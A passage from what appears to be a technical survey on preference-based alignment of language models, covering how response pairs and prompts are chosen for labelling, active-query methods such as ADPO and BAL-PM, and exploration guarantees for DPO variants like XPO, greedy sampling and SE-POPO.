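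Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. A student learns to prefer one teacher's answers to those of a weaker teacher, which moves it towards the first and away from the second. The student can improve if

(a₁ − a₂) × (1 − a₀²) > a₀ × e

where a₀, a₁ and a₂ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher match the truth, with 1 for a perfect match. The term e measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors.

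For example, a student with a₀ = 0.8 is right about 80% of the time, and teachers with a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.3 are right 67% and 60% of the time. The left side is then 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can improve as long as e is below 0.09. If a₂ rises to 0.45, the limit on e falls to 0.0225. When the teachers are close in quality, a small misleading difference between them can outweigh the useful one. With many dimensions, the teachers' errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's, so e tends to be small.

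A larger gap doesn't help equally on every task. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, taking the rejected solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model and the chosen ones from progressively stronger models. Using stronger models for the chosen solutions made little difference to mathematics scores but steadily improved results in science and coding. They also had an AI judge rate the reasoning in each solution. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in rating matched or beat training on all 16,500.

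They also trained the model on pairs in which the chosen solution had the wrong answer and the rejected one had the right answer, and its mathematics scores still rose slightly. So the difference between right and wrong answers can't explain all of the gain, though the chosen solutions may have contained better reasoning.

### Other training methods change the ranking

Melikidze and colleagues also trained policies with IPO, the loss that Tang and colleagues used, and SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token and doesn't use a reference policy. The mean gains were:

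| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

With SimPO, random selection's gain was only 0.015 below that of DRTS, about as much as results typically vary between runs. But random selection needed large datasets to do this well, while DRTS and DeltaUCB approached their best results with far fewer pairs. Training collapsed when InfoMax was used with IPO, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to almost nothing.

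Double Thompson sampling slightly outperformed random selection with IPO, so pairing two strong responses can produce useful training data under some methods. MaxMinLCB's pairs were almost useless with all three methods, even though its chosen and rejected responses had nearly the same average scores as double Thompson sampling's. The size of the quality gap therefore can't explain the difference in results, but the variety of the pairs might, since double Thompson sampling makes random draws while MaxMinLCB always picks the same pair for a given set of scores.

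The researchers tuned each training method's settings on an existing dataset and then used those settings for every selection rule. Some rules may have done badly with DPO partly because the settings didn't suit the pairs they selected.

### When the policy learns the writer's style

If the responses being compared always come from the same two models, the policy can learn those models' writing habits instead of what makes an answer good. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started with a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by an AI judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score by 4.8 points, while training on the replacement data lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several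 pairs of models.

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%. You could then guess which response was "chosen" by looking for bullet points, and toss a coin when both responses had them or neither did. You would be right

½ + ½ × (0.8 − 0.2) = 80%

of the time without reading a word. A policy can reduce DPO's loss in the same way, by using more bullet points. For one pair of models, Curci and colleagues found that formatting alone was enough to separate chosen from rejected mathematics answers almost perfectly. Collecting more data from the same two models wouldn't help, because every batch would contain the same pattern.

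Using nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four trained models. The judge-ranked data still gave much better results.

These findings conflict with the success of fixed pairs in the other two studies. Both of those studies trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which Curci and colleagues didn't test. However, Geng and colleagues also got good results with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. DeltaQwen's mixed results do fit the style explanation. It had the highest gain with DPO, but its pairs produced by far the least accurate reward model, and it did worse than random selection with IPO and SimPO.

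DRTS and DeltaUCB choose from thirty models, which should weaken the problem but may not remove it. Selecting for a large gap tends to put strong models' responses on the chosen side and weak models' on the rejected side. If strong models share a habit, such as writing longer answers, the policy can still learn it.

### Fewer labels, more responses

Melikidze and colleagues report that their rules match or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed those trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection or the older bandit rules. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full original dataset.

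This saves labels but takes more computing. At thirty responses per prompt, 10,000 pairs require 300,000 responses, while 60,000 random pairs require 120,000. The trade is a good one with human annotators. At $3 for ten pairs, the price that de Langis and colleagues paid, 50,000 fewer labels would save $15,000. With a cheap AI judge, generating the extra responses could cost more than labeling more pairs.

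A smaller pool of models can reduce the cost, but only if it includes both strong and weak ones:

| Models that wrote the responses | Mean gain with DRTS and DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |

With only the 15 largest models, DRTS did worse than random selection from all 30, presumably because there were too few weak responses to pair with the strong ones.

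None of the candidates in the 2026 study came from the policy being trained. The selection rule adapted to new labels, but DPO began only after the dataset was complete. In online collection, all the candidates usually come from the current policy and tend to be similar in quality, especially late in training. The study doesn't show how well DRTS would do with such small differences in quality.

A separate reward model would let a developer label one pair of responses and train on another, whereas DPO applied directly to the labelled pairs has to use the same pair for both. Annotators could compare the responses whose scores are most uncertain, as in Asghari and colleagues' system. The updated reward model could then score all the candidates, and DPO could train on the best and the worst, as in Dong and colleagues' recipe.

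## Which prompts are worth a label?

A developer usually has far more prompts than it can collect labels for, and some prompts would waste a label whichever two responses the annotator compared. A model asked "Are you an AI assistant?" says yes in slightly different words each time, so the annotator's choice is nearly random. For other prompts, one response is obviously better, and the reward model can predict the annotator's choice without a label.

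A label's value also depends on how often people send similar prompts. Suppose a label on an unusual contract clause would improve 10% of answers to similar prompts, but only 100 in every million user prompts are similar. That would make 10 answers better per million prompts. A label on a common kind of email might improve only 1% of answers to similar prompts, but with 10,000 of them per million, it would make 100 answers better. The contract label teaches the reward model more but helps fewer users. It would still be the better choice if a bad contract did more than ten times the harm of a bad email.

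### How uncertainty changes the mix of prompts

Choosing prompts by uncertainty alone ignores how common they are. Suppose 90% of users' prompts are everyday requests and 10% are specialist ones, and the reward model is uncertain about 5% of the everyday prompts and 60% of the specialist ones. Out of 1,000 prompts, selecting the uncertain ones gives 45 everyday prompts and 60 specialist ones, so specialist prompts make up 57% of the labelled data. If the reward model then becomes more certain about everyday requests, so that only 1% still qualify, the specialist share rises to 87%. Because training averages the loss over all the labels, the loss then depends mostly on accuracy on specialist prompts, which are only 10% of what users send.

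Weighting everyday labels more heavily would restore the proportions, but it wouldn't bring back the everyday prompts on which the reward model is confident and wrong. That is another reason to label a random sample as well. The experiments below mostly compare the finished models and don't check the selected prompts against real user traffic, so the size of the shift in practice is unknown.

### The prompt whose best answer is least certain

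Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose the prompt for which the value of the best response is least certain. They define a response's value as its chance of beating a random response to the same prompt, and put a lower and an upper bound on that chance. Their measure for each prompt is

highest upper bound − highest lower bound

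and the two bounds may belong to different responses.

| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 70% to 80% | 5% to 65% | 80 − 70 = 10 points |
| Recipe | 45% to 60% | 40% to 85% | 85 − 45 = 40 points |

Response B to the email prompt is the most uncertain, but even at its best it would be worse than A, so learning more about it wouldn't change which response to give. The rule picks the recipe prompt, then compares B, the recipe response with the highest upper bound, with a random one.

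Mehta and colleagues prove that, when scores are weighted sums of features, the final policy's shortfall on its worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(number of labels), so four times as many labels roughly halve it. Because the guarantee covers the worst prompt, a prompt that nobody sends counts as much as the most popular one. The guarantee is therefore more useful to a developer who fears rare but serious failures than to one who wants to please the average user.

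In simulations with known reward functions, the full method had lower regret than a version that chose responses the same way but picked prompts at random, so choosing the prompts helped in itself. The language-model experiments can't separate the effect of choosing prompts from that of choosing responses, because the baseline picked both at random. There, the policy wrote responses to a large batch of prompts, dropout provided the bounds, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the prompts with the highest measure. The method generally beat the baseline later in training, but Mehta and colleagues call the results somewhat noisy because they could do only a few repeat runs. Dropout is also a doubtful guide here, because the spread of its predictions need not shrink as labels accumulate.

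### Asking only when in doubt

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, let prompts arrive at random and decide only whether each one needs a label. Their theoretical algorithm, active proximal policy optimisation (APPO), handles each prompt as follows:

1. Take one response at random, and find the response that could plausibly beat it by the most.
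2. Calculate the uncertainty of the score gap between them, using the grid of past comparisons described earlier.
3. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, use the response found in step 1 and don't ask for a label.
4. Otherwise, draw a response from the current policy, ask an annotator to compare it with the random one, and update.

The algorithm's regret is at most of order d²/Δ, and it needs at most about d²/Δ² labels, where d is the number of features that determine a response's score and Δ is the smallest gap, over all prompts, between the best response's score and any worse response's score. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits are 200 for regret and 400 for labels. If Δ falls to 0.25, they rise to 400 and 1,600. Neither limit grows as the system handles more prompts.

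This works because the threshold, about Δ/√d, is small enough that when the algorithm doesn't ask for a label, any error in the estimated gap must be less than Δ. The response it picks must then be the best one, so the round adds no regret. Each label also reduces the uncertainty in one of d directions, so the algorithm asks for at most about d/Γ² labels when the threshold is Γ. With a threshold of Δ/√d, that limit is about d²/Δ².

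For real text, the limit is too high to be useful. Almost every good answer has a paraphrase that is very slightly worse, so Δ is close to zero. Even with a generous Δ of 0.1, a reward model with 4,000 features would need 1.6 billion labels. The developer also has to know Δ in advance to set the threshold, or find a good value by trial and error.

The practical version, active direct preference optimisation (ADPO), replaces the uncertainty calculation with the score gap that DPO implies. If the gap is below 1.5, meaning the model gives its predicted winner less than an 82% chance, ADPO asks for a label. If the gap is larger, it treats its own prediction as the label and trains on that. (The paper's formula prints this condition the other way round, but higher thresholds led to more requests, as they should under this version.)

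Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. They used a dataset of 62,000 labelled pairs but revealed a label only when the algorithm queried it. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, part-way through | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, complete | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without its own labels | 43,000 | 58.50 |
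| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

Ji and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version that ADPO matches DPO with about half the labels. That is accurate, but ordinary DPO had also almost reached its final score a little over halfway through. Selection alone didn't help, since ADPO did slightly worse than DPO when it skipped the pairs it was confident about instead of labelling them itself. When ADPO does label them, its lead over complete DPO comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On the other five, it averages 0.3 points less than DPO.

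Training a model on its own predictions is also risky. With a threshold of 1.0, ADPO used only 16,000 labels, but the model's score on school mathematics fell to 20.4, from 27.9 before training. ADPO would also keep requesting labels for the rhymed and unrhymed poems from the earlier example, although the even split between them is already well established.

### Prompts that draw varied answers

Another way to choose prompts is by how much the policy's responses vary. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) took 8,192 random prompts for a summarisation task, estimated the policy's entropy on each from eight samples, and kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy. The policy then wrote a pair of responses to each, and GPT-4 labelled the 128 pairs with the largest predicted score gap.

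These are the pairs that ADPO would label itself. Muldrew and colleagues want to catch confident mistakes, since surprising labels move the scores most. But unless the model's confident predictions are wrong more than half the time, labels on large-gap pairs move the scores no more, on average, than labels on evenly matched pairs. The rule may instead help because responses with very different scores are rarely near-duplicates. In their tests, choosing by entropy alone was little or no better than choosing at random, and estimating entropy takes about 65,000 sampled responses for each batch of 128 labels.

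*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a policy's responses to the same prompt differ in quality. The policy writes several responses, and a reward model gives the chance p that each would beat each of the others. Preference variance is the average of (p − ½)² over all pairs, and it ranges from 0 to 0.25.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to "Are you an AI assistant?", two with a score of 1.0 and two with a score of 1.1. The preference variance is about 0.0004. Now suppose it writes four answers to "How to hack a computer?", two that refuse and score 2 and two that comply and score −2. Each refusal has a 98% chance of being preferred to each answer that complies, so the preference variance is 0.155.

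Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO update from a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of its preference variance. A prompt with very low variance therefore can't change the policy much, but high variance doesn't guarantee a large change. Because of the cube root, the variances above differ by a factor of about 370, but the limits on the updates differ by a factor of only about 7.

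A high preference variance means that some responses are clearly preferred over others. The policy could learn a lot from the hacking prompt even though the reward model would learn little from a label on it. The same is true of the pairs that DRTS and DeltaUCB choose.

In most of the experiments, the reward model supplied the labels. Training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave length-controlled win rates 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than training on a random half. Guo and colleagues also used the existing labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, where training on the top 10% of prompts gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset. They call these labels human, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* that GPT-4 produced them. The UltraFeedback experiment also did not include a random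 10% of prompts for comparison, so some of the reduction in labels may have been possible without any selection.

Even so, this method could require 54,000 fewer labels for 60,000 prompts, but the policy would first have to generate five responses to every prompt, or 300,000 in all. The variances also become outdated as the policy changes, so an online system would have to recalculate them.

### Why spread-out comparisons teach more

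The methods so far score each prompt separately. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, instead chooses a whole set of measurements that will work well together. Suppose a response's score is

a × accuracy + b × brevity

and a developer has 100 labels to estimate the weights a and b. Each pair of responses differs by some amount in accuracy and some amount in brevity. If annotators split about evenly on every pair, each label carries 0.25 units of information about the score gap, and the typical errors are:

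| Differences in accuracy and brevity | Error in each weight | Error in a + b | Error in a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs at (1, 0.9), 50 at (0.9, 1) | 2.0 | 0.21 | 4.0 |
| 50 pairs at (1, 0), 50 at (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50 pairs at (1, 1), 50 at (1, −1) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

In the first set, the more accurate response is nearly always the briefer one, so annotators' choices can't show which quality they care about. The third set includes pairs that force a choice between accuracy and brevity, which makes it possible to estimate separately how much weight annotators give each. This set does better than testing one quality at a time because each pair provides information about both weights.

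Under a common criterion called D-optimality, the developer chooses the set that makes the confidence region for all the weights as small as possible, which here is the third set. But if users' prompts almost never involve a conflict between accuracy and brevity, the developer needs to know only a + b, and the first set estimates that best. Spreading out the comparisons is best for predicting every kind of choice equally well, which may not be what users need.

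### Why batches need variety

When annotators label prompts in batches, the prompts the reward model is most uncertain about tend to be similar. If the model is uncertain about contracts, a hundred contract prompts may rank highest, although labeling a few of them would remove most of the uncertainty they share.

Suppose uncertainty about contracts, measured as a variance, starts at 1, and each label adds 0.25 to the inverse of the variance. Ten labels on nearly identical contract prompts would reduce the variance to 1/(1 + 10 × 0.25) = 0.29, a drop of 0.71. Ten labels spread across ten unrelated topics that each start at 0.7 would reduce each one to about 0.6, a total drop of 1.04. The second batch reduces total uncertainty more, even though each prompt in it looked less valuable at the start.

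Melo, Tigas and colleagues found this problem in real data in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024). They used the human labels that Stiennon and colleagues had collected on summaries of Reddit posts, where many pairs share a prompt. When they chose which pairs to label using only an ensemble's disagreement, only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct. The resulting preference model was no better than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

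Their method, BAL-PM, scores each pair by

ensemble disagreement + β × novelty of the prompt

where β sets the balance between the two terms (it isn't the KL weight). A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a prompt is more novel if few others lie close to it and the batch and earlier labels include few of its neighbours. BAL-PM updates the novelty after each pick, so choosing one contract prompt makes similar ones less attractive. Like Lin and colleagues' gradient method, it can do this without waiting for the annotator's answer.

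BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences between summaries of Reddit posts equally well, and 68% fewer for summaries of news articles, which weren't in its training data. The reduction on Reddit posts was about the same with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. Melo and colleagues didn't train a policy, so the results show only that the preference model needed fewer labels.

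Favouring novel prompts can worsen the shift away from users' prompts, because a prompt with few neighbours is often one that few people send. Melo and colleagues warn that BAL-PM could favour nonsensical prompts if the language model's embeddings of them are widely spread. This could be a serious danger with millions of prompts from the web, though it wasn't with a fixed set of Reddit posts.

### Choosing prompts before writing responses

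Preference variance and entropy save labels at the cost of extra computing. Zhang and colleagues' system, DOTA, saves computing by choosing prompts before the policy has written any responses to them:

1. Take a random 3% of the prompts, have the policy write a pair of responses to each, and let a reward model pick the winners.
2. Use these examples to train a small model that guesses from a prompt alone which other prompts would lead to similar pairs.
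3. Group all the prompts into clusters, about 125 of them in one dataset.
4. Pick a cluster, write and label responses to a few of its prompts, and update the cluster's score. Repeat until the system has used 30% of the prompts.
5. Train the policy on the new pairs, and run two more rounds of selection and training.

The cluster's score is the average of ln(probability of the rejected response / probability of the chosen one) under the current policy, plus a bonus for clusters the system has rarely tried. A high average means the policy is more likely to write the rejected response. Zhang and colleagues argue that such pairs produce larger updates, but their derivation shows that the update depends on how this ratio changes with the model's parameters, not on how large it is. The score is also higher for pairs in which the chosen response is longer, because a longer text has a lower total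 probability. The support for using this score therefore has to come from the experiments.

These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with accuracy averaged over tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding:

| Prompts used in each round | Computation (10¹⁸ operations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 5.8 | 39.3% |
| All | 19.8 | 42.4% |
| Best 30%, after writing responses to all | 10.8 | 42.7% |
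| 30% chosen by DOTA | 6.0 | 42.8% |

DOTA was as accurate as training on everything but needed less than a third of the computation, only slightly more than random selection. The reduction was similar for two smaller models. The bonus for neglected clusters was important, since always choosing the cluster with the highest average gave an accuracy of only 40.9%. But the bonus doesn't depend on a cluster's size, so a cluster of 50 unusual prompts gets as much exploration as a cluster of 5,000 common ones.

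A reward model supplied every label, so the threefold saving is in computing. With human annotators, Zhang and colleagues' method would also need fewer labels than a method that labels every prompt. But each cluster's score depends on which responses won, so the system would have to wait for the annotators' labels before choosing its next prompts.

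## Must the model be pushed to explore?

The selection rules so far choose among prompts and responses that already exist, so they can't pick a response that the policy almost never writes. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and its score is 1 higher than that of every other response. Ordinary sampling would need about a million draws to produce it once. How much this matters depends on the KL penalty:

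| β | Probability of the response under the best policy | Loss from using the reference policy for a million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 2,200 |
| 0.07 | 62% | 67,000 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 310,000 |

The loss is measured in points of reward, after subtracting the KL penalty. At β = 1, even the best policy would produce this response only about three times in a million, so a developer who never finds it loses almost nothing. At β = 0.05, the best policy would produce it almost every time.

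Small values of β are realistic. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best values for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02. But β matters only relative to the scores, so a lead of 10 points at β = 0.5 gives the same best policy as a lead of 1 point at β = 0.05. The odds of sampling an answer also have to include every version of it. If a thousand equally good paraphrases each have a probability of one in a million, ordinary sampling will produce one of them about once in a thousand draws.

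### How long ordinary sampling can take

Plain online DPO explores passively, since both responses simply come from the current policy. Xie and colleagues prove that this can fail for a very long time when β is small. They consider a prompt with only two possible responses and a reference policy that rarely writes the better one. With some fixed probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first

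½ × exp(1/(8β))

rounds falls short of the best policy by at least 1/8 of a point. That is 6 rounds at β = 0.05, about 260 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. These are minimum waits, and the real wait can be much longer, as the one-in-a-million example shows.

The same result holds for offline DPO and for DPO with periodic collection. The cause is that the policy gets no labels on responses it never writes. Distribution shift isn't the cause, because online DPO's responses always come from the current policy. Xie and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. People can often recognise a correct proof that they couldn't have written, so their feedback could in principle take a model beyond human ability. But the model is unlikely to write a new and correct proof by chance.

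### A term that makes DPO optimistic

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Xie and colleagues propose as a remedy, adds one term to DPO:

1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, and the reference policy writes another.
2. An annotator picks the better one.
3. Training updates the policy to reduce

DPO loss on all labels so far + α × sum of ln(policy probability of each response the reference policy wrote)

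where α sets the strength of the push. The added term makes the reference policy's responses less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses.

In this example, the one-in-a-million response is C, and the only others are A and B, which annotators like equally. As in the earlier coverage example, DPO's loss is the same whether the policy keeps A and B at about 50% each or gives them 5% each and C 90%. This is a danger in offline training, but it lets XPO explore. Since ln(0.05) is lower than ln(0.5), XPO's added term favours the second policy, which usually writes C, and annotators then compare C with A or B. If C is better by 1 point, they choose it 73% of the time. If it is worse, training on their labels lowers its probability again.

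This is a form of optimism because, in DPO, β times a response's log-ratio equals its score minus the prompt's value. Lowering the probability of A therefore implies that the prompt's value is higher than A's score, which is only possible if a better response exists. At β = 0.05, the policy that writes C 90% of the time implies that C scores 0.8 points higher than A. At β = 1, the same policy would imply a lead of 16 points, which the proof rules out if scores have a narrow range.

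Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to √(C/T) as the number of labels, T, grows. The coverability, C, measures how well a single, ideally chosen mixture of responses could cover every policy the learner is considering. With only two possible responses, an even mix covers both, so C is at most 2 even if the reference policy almost never writes one of them. XPO's guarantee therefore avoids online DPO's exponential dependence on 1/β. But in the earlier example of one secret response among 10⁴⁷⁰, C is also about 10⁴⁷⁰, and optimism can't make up for the lack of clues about what to try.

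The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the best policy is among those the learner can represent, and that scores and log-ratios are bounded. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss. Xie and colleagues expect finding that minimum to become harder as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

### Bonuses for the uncertain and the new

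*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) describes a similar method, SELM. It adds an optimistic term when fitting the reward, then rewrites the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does. The aim is to stop training from settling too early on responses that look best only because the reward model is inaccurate away from its data. SELM consistently improved Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark MT-Bench and academic tests, with little extra computation. Xie and colleagues note that SELM has no proven limit on the number of labels it needs.

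The count-based method of Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewards novelty directly, with a bonus proportional to the 1/√(number of appearances) described earlier. If the bonus is 0.1/√(number of appearances), a response that has appeared 4 times gets 0.04 more than one that has appeared 100 times. This difference multiplies the odds of the rarer response under the best policy by 2.2 at β = 0.05, but by only 1.04 at β = 1. The size of the bonus therefore has to suit the penalty.

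In practice, training can apply a count bonus only to responses that the policy has sampled. The bonus makes a rare response more likely to appear again, but it does little to make that response appear the first time unless the policy has already been rewarded for something similar.

### Why following the estimates can be enough

In October 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that a learner can do well without being pushed to explore. Their method, greedy sampling, fits scores to the labels collected so far and uses the policy that would be best if those scores were right. Each pair contains one response from that policy and one from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Regret in bandit problems more usually grows with the square root, which increases about 32-fold between a thousand rounds and a million, while the logarithm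 doubles.

This is surprising because, in an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner may never go back to a good option that started with a few losses. With a KL penalty, however, the best policy always keeps some randomness and never abandons a response entirely. The proof uses this in three steps:

1. Small errors in the scores cost very little. Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference policy writes each half the time, and β = 1. Misjudging the gap by 0.1 costs 0.00125 points per response, and misjudging it by 0.2 costs 0.005. Doubling the error quadruples the loss.
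2. The labelled responses cover what later policies will write. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps every candidate for the best policy within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy, as noted earlier. A learner that is accurate on its past responses therefore can't be very inaccurate on its next ones.
3. More labels reduce the errors. After t labels, the average squared error is roughly proportional to 1/t, and so is the loss in the next round. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T is approximately ln T, so total regret grows logarithmically.

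Wu and colleagues use the eluder dimension for the last step. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (September 2026), Wang, Hong and Wang average over past rounds instead, which removes the eluder dimension from the limit. Both papers assume a finite set of candidate scoring rules that includes the true one. They also cover the general preference model, assuming that the true preference model is among the candidates.

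In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which had six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling and optimistic methods had similar regret. The optimistic methods did slightly better as the number of rounds grew.

### The penalty decides

Wu and colleagues' limit on regret includes a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. In the opening example at β = 0.05, a greedy learner that stays near the reference policy loses about 0.31 points per response until it happens to sample the best one. It could lose 310,000 points in a million rounds without exceeding a limit of 485 million times a logarithm. The result is therefore compatible with Xie and colleagues' proof that passive exploration can fail, because regret can grow steadily for an exponentially long time before the logarithmic limit constrains it.

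Wang and colleagues make the trade-off explicit. Ignoring constants and the logarithmic factors that the two limits share, regret under the Bradley-Terry model is at most

greedy: (1/β) × exp(2/β) × ln T

optimistic: d/β or √(d × T), whichever is smaller

where d is the eluder dimension. The greedy limit is lower than d/β when exp(2/β) × ln T is less than d. For a reward model with d = 4,000 and a million rounds, this requires β to be above about 0.35. With d = 100, the threshold rises to about 1. A richer reward model makes greedy sampling look better by comparison, because an optimistic learner has more uncertain possibilities to try.

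These thresholds come from comparing upper limits on regret, so they don't show exactly where one method starts to outperform the other. The limits may also get tighter. For the general preference model, Wu and colleagues' full limit includes an exp(9/β) term, and Wang and colleagues reduce the combined factor at β = 1 from about 8,100 to 2.7.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small simulation with three prompts, three responses and five candidate scoring rules, using numerical rewards instead of preferences. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic method when the penalty was strong or moderate. The optimistic method did better when the penalty was very weak, because greedy sampling could then get stuck on a worse response.

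### An optimistic learner can test the wrong pair

Optimism doesn't help if no label tests the optimistic guess. Li and Yan show how this can happen with value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), a relative of XPO in which the current policy writes both responses. Since only score gaps affect choices, VPO measures scores against a baseline. Suppose the reference policy writes responses A, B and C equally often, and the baseline is A, which is better than B and C by 1 point. There is a 4/9 chance that the first pair doesn't include A. The label then doesn't show how B or C compares with A, so an optimistic learner assumes that at least one of them is far better than A. The policy almost stops writing A, so nearly all later labels compare only B and C and can't correct the mistake.

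With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, the probability of A falls to about two in a billion. Li and Yan prove that VPO has at least a 16% chance of staying at least half a point below the best policy for ½ × exp(1/β) rounds, or about 240 million. In this case optimism itself keeps VPO from finding the best response, which the reference policy writes a third of the time.

XPO and SELM avoid this problem, in Li and Yan's analysis, by comparing new responses with the reference policy's. But if the reference policy's responses are too poor, these comparisons can reveal little about which new response is best. Suppose the reference policy nearly always writes a response that scores 0, while two one-in-a-million responses score 10 and 8. Both beat the poor response almost every time, so the labels barely distinguish them. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 1/64, a learner of this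 kind falls short by at least 0.01 points for about 11,000 rounds. The guaranteed loss is small, but at β = 0.05 a policy that splits evenly between the two good responses loses nearly one point.

They compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the response it is compared against improves during training. They prove that regret then grows no faster than T^((β + 1)/(β + 2)), which is close to √T for small β and equals T^⅔ at β = 1. The other factors in the bound are not exponential. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry choices, a single prompt, a finite list of responses, and a reference policy that doesn't make strongly preferred responses too rare relative to worse ones. Because the bound grows with the number of responses, it is too large to be useful for a list of 10⁴⁷⁰ texts. The paper includes no experiments.

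Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding exponential factors necessarily slows progress over time. Wang and colleagues' optimistic limit is evidence against this, at least when scores lie between 0 and 1. It does not depend exponentially on 1/β, and regret still grows only logarithmically for a fixed list of responses.

### When one response nearly always wins

Scores can cover a wide range when some answers are clearly right and others clearly wrong. XPO's limit on the shortfall includes a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of scores. The number of labels needed grows with the square of this factor, exp(4R), which is 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5.

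The exponential appears because an almost certain choice carries little information about the score gap. In 1,000 comparisons with a response that scores 0, a response that scores 7 would lose about once and one that scores 5 about seven times, so telling them apart this way would take a great many labels. If annotators compared the two good responses directly, the better one would win 88% of the time, and a couple of dozen labels would usually be enough.

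Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, therefore use progressively stronger opponents. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in stages:

1. The reference policy is the first opponent.
2. In each round, the current policy writes one response, the opponent writes the other, and an annotator picks the better one.
3. The update combines the DPO loss with a bonus for policies that the learner expects to beat the opponent often. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so an implausibly high score earns hardly any extra bonus.
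4. At the end of the stage, the average of the stage's policies becomes the new opponent, and training starts again from the reference policy.

If the opponent is much worse than the best response, a policy that beats it nearly every time must score at least a fixed amount higher. About R stages are therefore enough to produce a strong opponent. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of labels grows in proportion to R⁷ instead of exponentially. For R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000.

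The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that their probabilities are also weighted sums of known features, though an appendix extends the result to more general models. The proof also requires β to be well below 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million labels, and the best policy to have a limited KL divergence from the reference policy. SE-POPO's guarantee therefore applies when the penalty is close to zero, which is where the greedy guarantee is weakest.

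Chen and colleagues used ordinary DPO, without a bonus, to compare training on pairs written entirely by the latest policy with training on pairs in which the starting model wrote one response. After three rounds, the policy trained the first way beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, and the other policy beat it 89.4% of the time. The gap in average reward was much larger, because rewards barely improved between the second and third rounds when the starting model wrote one response. A policy that already wins nearly 90% of its comparisons gets few labels that help it improve.

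Zhang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) object in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* that SE-POPO's analysis measures regret by the chance of beating a fixed opponent instead of by scores. SE-POPO guarantees a good score for the finished policy, but not for the responses that people see during training.

Their own algorithm starts with the response that has the highest estimated score. It then chooses the opponent with the highest value of

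estimated score + 2 × the most its score could plausibly rise relative to the first response

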